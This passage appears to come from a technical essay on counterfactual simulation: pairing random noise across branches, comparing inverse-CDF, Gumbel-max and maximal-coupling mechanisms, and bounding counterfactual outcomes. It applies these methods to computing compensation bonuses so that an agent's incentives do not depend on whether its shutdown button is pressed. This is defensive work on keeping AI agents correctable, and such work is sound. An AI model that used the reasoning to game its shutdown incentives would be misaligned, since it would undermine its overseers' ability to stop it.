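Most programs get their random numbers from a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence. Buffalo and colleagues show that starting both branches with the same seed often fails to make them share noise. In their example, a program goes through a list of people and draws a number to determine whether each one catches a disease, then another for the incubation time if they do. Without a vaccine, person 1 catches the disease and uses two numbers, so person 2 gets the third. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program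 skips the incubation draw and person 2 gets the second number instead. This can change whether person 2 catches the disease, even though nothing in the model connects the two people.

A shutdown has the same effect. If the robot stops before it reaches the customer, the program never draws a number for whether the customer is at home, and every later event gets a different number from the one it gets in the unpressed branch. The averages within each branch stay correct, because all the numbers are equally random. But the pairs no longer share their noise, so the variance may not fall and can even rise.

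Buffalo and colleagues recommend calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "customer at home, trip 12". Skipping one event then doesn't change the random numbers for the others. They also describe how to test for misaligned noise by simulating a placebo vaccine that uses extra random draws but protects nobody. If the results differ from those without a vaccine, the noise is misaligned, although identical results don't prove that it is aligned. For the button, the designers could simulate a press that does nothing except use up a few random numbers.

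Choosing the labels requires judgement. Suppose a patient sees one nurse in the first scenario and a different, equally infectious nurse in the second. The program can attach the random number to the appointment, so that the patient gets the same draw with either nurse, or to the patient and nurse together, so that a new nurse means a new draw. Both choices give the right infection rate, but they give different answers about whether this patient would have stayed healthy with the other nurse. Buffalo and colleagues stress that no program can make the choice automatically.

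### Four ways to pair the outcomes

Even when both branches use the same random number for an event, the designers have to decide how that number produces an outcome. Suppose the pressed branch yields 0, 5 or 10 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the unpressed branch yields the same values with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The means are 3.5 and 6.5, so the mean difference is 3 however we pair the outcomes.

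**Independent sampling** draws a separate random number for each branch. The branches agree with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.29.

The **inverse-CDF mechanism**, used in the earlier example with four categories, draws one random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to select a segment of that interval in each branch. It is named after the cumulative distribution function, which adds up the probabilities of the outcomes in order. With the order 0, 5, 10, the boundaries between the segments are at 0.5 and 0.8 in the pressed branch, and at 0.2 and 0.5 in the unpressed one. A draw of 0.3, for example, gives 0 with a press and 5 without one. The branches agree if the number is below 0.2 or above 0.8, which happens with probability 0.40.

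**Gumbel-max** is the mechanism that Oberst and Sontag proposed for counterfactual questions about outcomes with several categories. It gives each outcome its own random number:

1. For each outcome, draw a number u between 0 and 1 and calculate g = −log(−log u). The result follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
2. In each branch, add g to the logarithm of the outcome's probability.
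3. Choose the outcome with the largest total, using the same values of g in both branches.

Suppose the values of g for 0, 5 and 10 are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.6. The totals in the pressed branch are 0.31, −0.90 and −1.01, so the outcome is 0. In the unpressed branch they are −0.61, −0.90 and −0.09, so the outcome is 10. For abduction, Oberst and Sontag either redraw g until the values reproduce the observed outcome, or draw the winning total first and then the others, restricted to values below it.

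They chose this mechanism for a property they call counterfactual stability, which means that one outcome can replace another only if its probability is multiplied by a larger factor. Removing the press multiplies the probabilities of 0, 5 and 10 by 0.4, 1 and 2.5, so it can raise the outcome but never lower it.

**Maximal coupling** makes the branches agree as often as possible:

1. For each outcome, take the smaller of its two probabilities. This gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7.
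2. With probability 0.7, draw one outcome in these proportions and use it in both branches.
3. Otherwise, draw each branch's outcome from the probability it has left over. The pressed branch has only 0 left and the unpressed branch has only 10.

To compare Gumbel-max with the others, we need to know how often it produces each pair. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, prove that both branches yield outcome i with probability

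1 / (1 + Σ_j max(p_j/p_i, q_j/q_i)),

where p and q are the probabilities in the two branches and the sum covers all the other outcomes. In the example, this gives 1/(1 + 1.5 + 2.5) = 0.2 for the outcome 0, the same for 10, and 1/(1 + 1.67 + 1.67) = 0.23 for 5. The total is 0.63. Stability rules out any fall, so the rest of the table follows from the probabilities in each branch.

| Mechanism | N − S is negative | N − S is 0 | N − S is 5 | N − S is 10 | Mean | Variance |
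|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3 | 30.5 |
| Inverse-CDF | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Gumbel-max | 0 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 3 | 17.5 |
| Maximal coupling | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 3 | 21 |

Maximal coupling makes the branches agree most often, but its variance is more than three times that of the inverse-CDF mechanism because the branches are further apart when they differ. They agree in 70% of cases under maximal coupling and are 10 apart in the rest, whereas under the inverse-CDF mechanism they agree in 40% of cases and are never more than 5 apart.

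No pairing has a lower variance than the inverse-CDF mechanism with the outcomes sorted by value. Suppose that in two pairs the larger N goes with the smaller S. Swapping the two values of S increases the sum of the products N × S by the gap between the values of N times the gap between the values of S. This raises the covariance and so lowers the variance. Repeating such swaps puts both branches in the same order, which is how the inverse-CDF mechanism pairs them.

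The sorting is essential. If we list the outcomes as 0, 10, 5 in both branches, the mechanism produces the same pairs as maximal coupling, and the variance is 21. If we list them in ascending order in one branch and descending order in the other, the variance is 61, twice that of independent sampling.

Gumbel-max matches outcomes by their labels, so it helps only if the same outcomes can occur in both branches, a limitation that matters for a shutdown button. The delivery robot scores 15 or 5 without a press and 3 or 1 with one. If the designers apply Gumbel-max directly to these scores, the branches share no outcomes and use entirely different values of g, so their scores are sampled independently. With the button set by hand, the difference between the scores then has a variance of 26. The inverse-CDF mechanism pairs 15 with 3 and 5 with 1, which reduces the variance to 16. Gumbel-max achieves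 the same result if the designers apply it to the roads, which are the same in both branches.

Maximal coupling has a different limitation, because it needs the probabilities of both branches at once. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no mechanism that uses only one branch's probabilities and the shared noise can achieve maximal agreement for every pair of distributions over three outcomes. Needing both branches' probabilities is a problem when one unpressed branch has to be paired with many pressed ones, as in a factory whose button people can press at 25 different times. Gumbel-max needs only one branch's probabilities and the shared noise, and its branches always agree at least half as often as they would under maximal coupling.

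Lorberbom and colleagues also optimise the choice of mechanism. They define a family of mechanisms, including Gumbel-max, that all give the correct probabilities within each branch, and use machine learning to find the one with the lowest variance for a given kind of comparison. The trained mechanisms had lower variance than fixed ones such as Gumbel-max, including on comparisons not used in training.

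### What real records can and cannot correct

Designers can also draw the noise from records of real cases, by abduction, instead of generating it from a model. Buesing and colleagues did this in 2018 in experiments with a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, lost 1 for each box it pushed off, and earned 10 more for solving the puzzle. In each observation, each tile appeared empty with probability 0.9, whatever it contained.

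Buesing and colleagues predicted the scores of three policies that ranged from almost perfect to almost random. They trained separate models to infer the starting position from the first 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 steps of a record, and ran the policies from about 100,000 inferred positions. The error shrank as the models received more steps. Importance sampling, another common method, gives more weight to recorded games that resemble what the new policy would do. Its relative error was above 0.8 for all three policies because the random policy played too differently from them.

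Inferred positions also helped in training. Buesing and colleagues simulated ten new games from each inferred position and used them to improve a policy. This policy outperformed one trained on positions generated by the model and one trained on positions inferred from the first observation alone.

The improvement came from correcting a biased model of the starting positions, not from reducing variance. Since every move in the puzzle has a fixed result, the experiments didn't test the choice of mechanism either. They do suggest that if the circumstances that lead to a press are hard to model, records of real presses can be useful for the compensation even when only the mean matters.

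Records help much less when the model has the wrong rules. Oberst and Sontag simulated hospital patients with sepsis, learned a model from 1,000 records with each patient's glucose level and diabetes status hidden, and used it to find a new treatment policy. Importance sampling, fresh simulation and counterfactual simulation all gave the new policy a higher estimated value than the one that had produced the records, but it was actually worse. The individual counterfactuals helped reveal the mistake. In about 10% of the records, the patient died but the model predicted survival under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

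### Bounds over all mechanisms

When an objective depends on the pairing, designers can calculate the range of results across all possible mechanisms. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) do this in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* for environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They consider every list that specifies a next state for each combination of state and action. A possible mechanism is any assignment of probabilities to these lists that reproduces the environment's known behaviour.

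Searching through them directly is impractical. An environment with ten states and four actions has 10^40 lists. Lally and colleagues prove that simple formulas give the same answer. If the observed outcome had probability o, and another action leads to some different outcome with probability r, then the probability that the other action would have led there in this case lies between

max(0, (o + r − 1)/o) and min(1, r/o).

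These bounds are often too wide to be useful, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions, counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, an outcome that occurred can't become less likely in the counterfactual, and one that was possible but didn't occur can't become more likely. Gumbel-max can violate monotonicity. In an example with three states, it raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.65 for a state that was possible but didn't occur.

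Neither assumption narrows the bounds for a shutdown button, because both apply only when the two actions can lead to the same state. A state that records a press can't occur without one, so the pressed and unpressed branches have no states in common.

The same reasoning applies to the example with outcomes of 0, 5 and 10. Suppose the designers give a separate bonus for each trajectory, equal to the expected value of N given the observed S. A press yields 0 half the time. The bonus after a 0 can range from (0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 5)/0.5 = 3, if these cases coincide with the worst half of the unpressed outcomes, to 10, if they coincide with the best half.

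| Mechanism | Bonus after S = 0 | Bonus after S = 5 | Bonus after S = 10 | Mean bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Inverse-CDF | 3 | 10 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Gumbel-max | 5.31 | 6.15 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Maximal coupling | 6 | 5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Lowest possible in each case | 3 | 1.67 | 0 | 2 |
| Highest possible in each case | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Every mechanism gives a mean bonus of 6.5, yet the averages of the bounds are 2 and 10. No single mechanism can give the lowest bonus in all three cases, because there are only enough bad unpressed outcomes for some of the presses. Averaging the bounds therefore exaggerates the uncertainty about the mean, so designers who need only the mean should estimate it directly.

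The same gap appears in experiments. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) extended the method to environments whose probabilities they had to learn from data. In a simulated grid world, they calculated bounds on the reward a better policy would have received on each of 100 recorded paths, then averaged the bounds. The policy's true average reward was 333.

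| Paths used to learn the environment | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Environment known exactly | 249 | 387 |

More data moved the bounds closer to 249 and 387, but it can't close the gap between those two values, which exists because the mechanism is unknown. In a similar test in the 2025 paper, Gumbel-max also estimated a policy's average return almost correctly.

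The choice of mechanism mattered when Lally and colleagues chose a policy for one recorded path at a time. They compared policies based on Gumbel-max with policies that had the highest lower bound on the result across all mechanisms, evaluating each policy under the mechanism least favourable to it. In the sepsis simulation, the bound-based policies averaged 1,660 in this worst case and the Gumbel-max policies averaged −85. In an unpredictable grid world, the results were −81 and −230 respectively. The bounds were also 4 to 251 times faster to compute, because estimating each probability under Gumbel-max took many random draws.

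The question in the 2026 paper is how few actions one would have to change to secure a better outcome. On one path that ended in a fire, changing one action avoided the fire in most cases but never reached the goal. Changing two actions reached the goal in over 60% of cases. Gumbel-max often underestimated the number of changes needed because it assumed a favourable mechanism.

### Choosing a mechanism

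If only the mean matters, designers can choose whichever mechanism gives the most precise estimate for a given amount of computing time. The inverse-CDF mechanism reduced the variance in the example from 30.5 to 6, so it is worth using unless a shared pair takes more than five times as long to simulate as a separate one. In a long simulation, nobody can sort the outcomes of every random event by their effect on the final score, so the practical way to compare mechanisms is a short trial run of each. If the shutdown utility is constant and known, designers can skip simulating the pressed branch.

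They should also check that the estimated mean stays the same when they change the mechanism. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error in the example is 0.024 for the inverse-CDF mechanism and 0.055 for independent sampling, so the two estimates should usually be within about 0.12 of each other. A larger gap means that either a bug in the program changes the probabilities within a branch or the objective depends on the pairing.

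The check has to include mechanisms that pair the outcomes very differently. A payment that cannot fall below zero would average 3 with the inverse-CDF mechanism, Gumbel-max or maximal coupling, but 4 with independent sampling and 5 with the outcomes paired in opposite orders. Comparing the two extreme pairings is therefore a better test than comparing two popular mechanisms.

If the pairing does matter, low variance is no reason to believe in a mechanism. In *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models*, Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026) tested the effect of choosing the wrong mechanism, using artificial data from models whose counterfactual answers they knew. Some of the outcomes had a natural order, as credit-risk categories do, and the right mechanism used a single random number and respected that order. Using Gumbel-max instead roughly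 tripled the error in the counterfactual answers, although the model still fitted the observations about equally well. More data improved the fit but did not remove the counterfactual error. Imposing an order on categories that had none was easier to detect, because it made the fit worse. With only two outcomes the problem disappears, since Gumbel-max and the ordered mechanism produce the same pairs.

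The justification therefore has to come from knowledge of how the outcomes arise. Sometimes the designers have that knowledge because they wrote the mechanism themselves. A language model's sampler, for example, is ordinary software, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that the standard one in the PyTorch programming library is a version of Gumbel-max. If some of the randomness in an agent's outcomes comes from its own sampler, the designers can replay that part exactly. They can't replay traffic or weather, so they have to argue that a certain event would have turned out the same way without the press.

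Without such an argument, the designers can report bounds, such as a bonus between 3 and 10 after a score of 0. But an agent needs a definite bonus. The designers can provide one by changing the objective so that it no longer depends on the pairing. In the example, they can give a bonus of 6.5 after every press, whatever the pressed branch yields, and calculate it from trials with a disconnected button alone.
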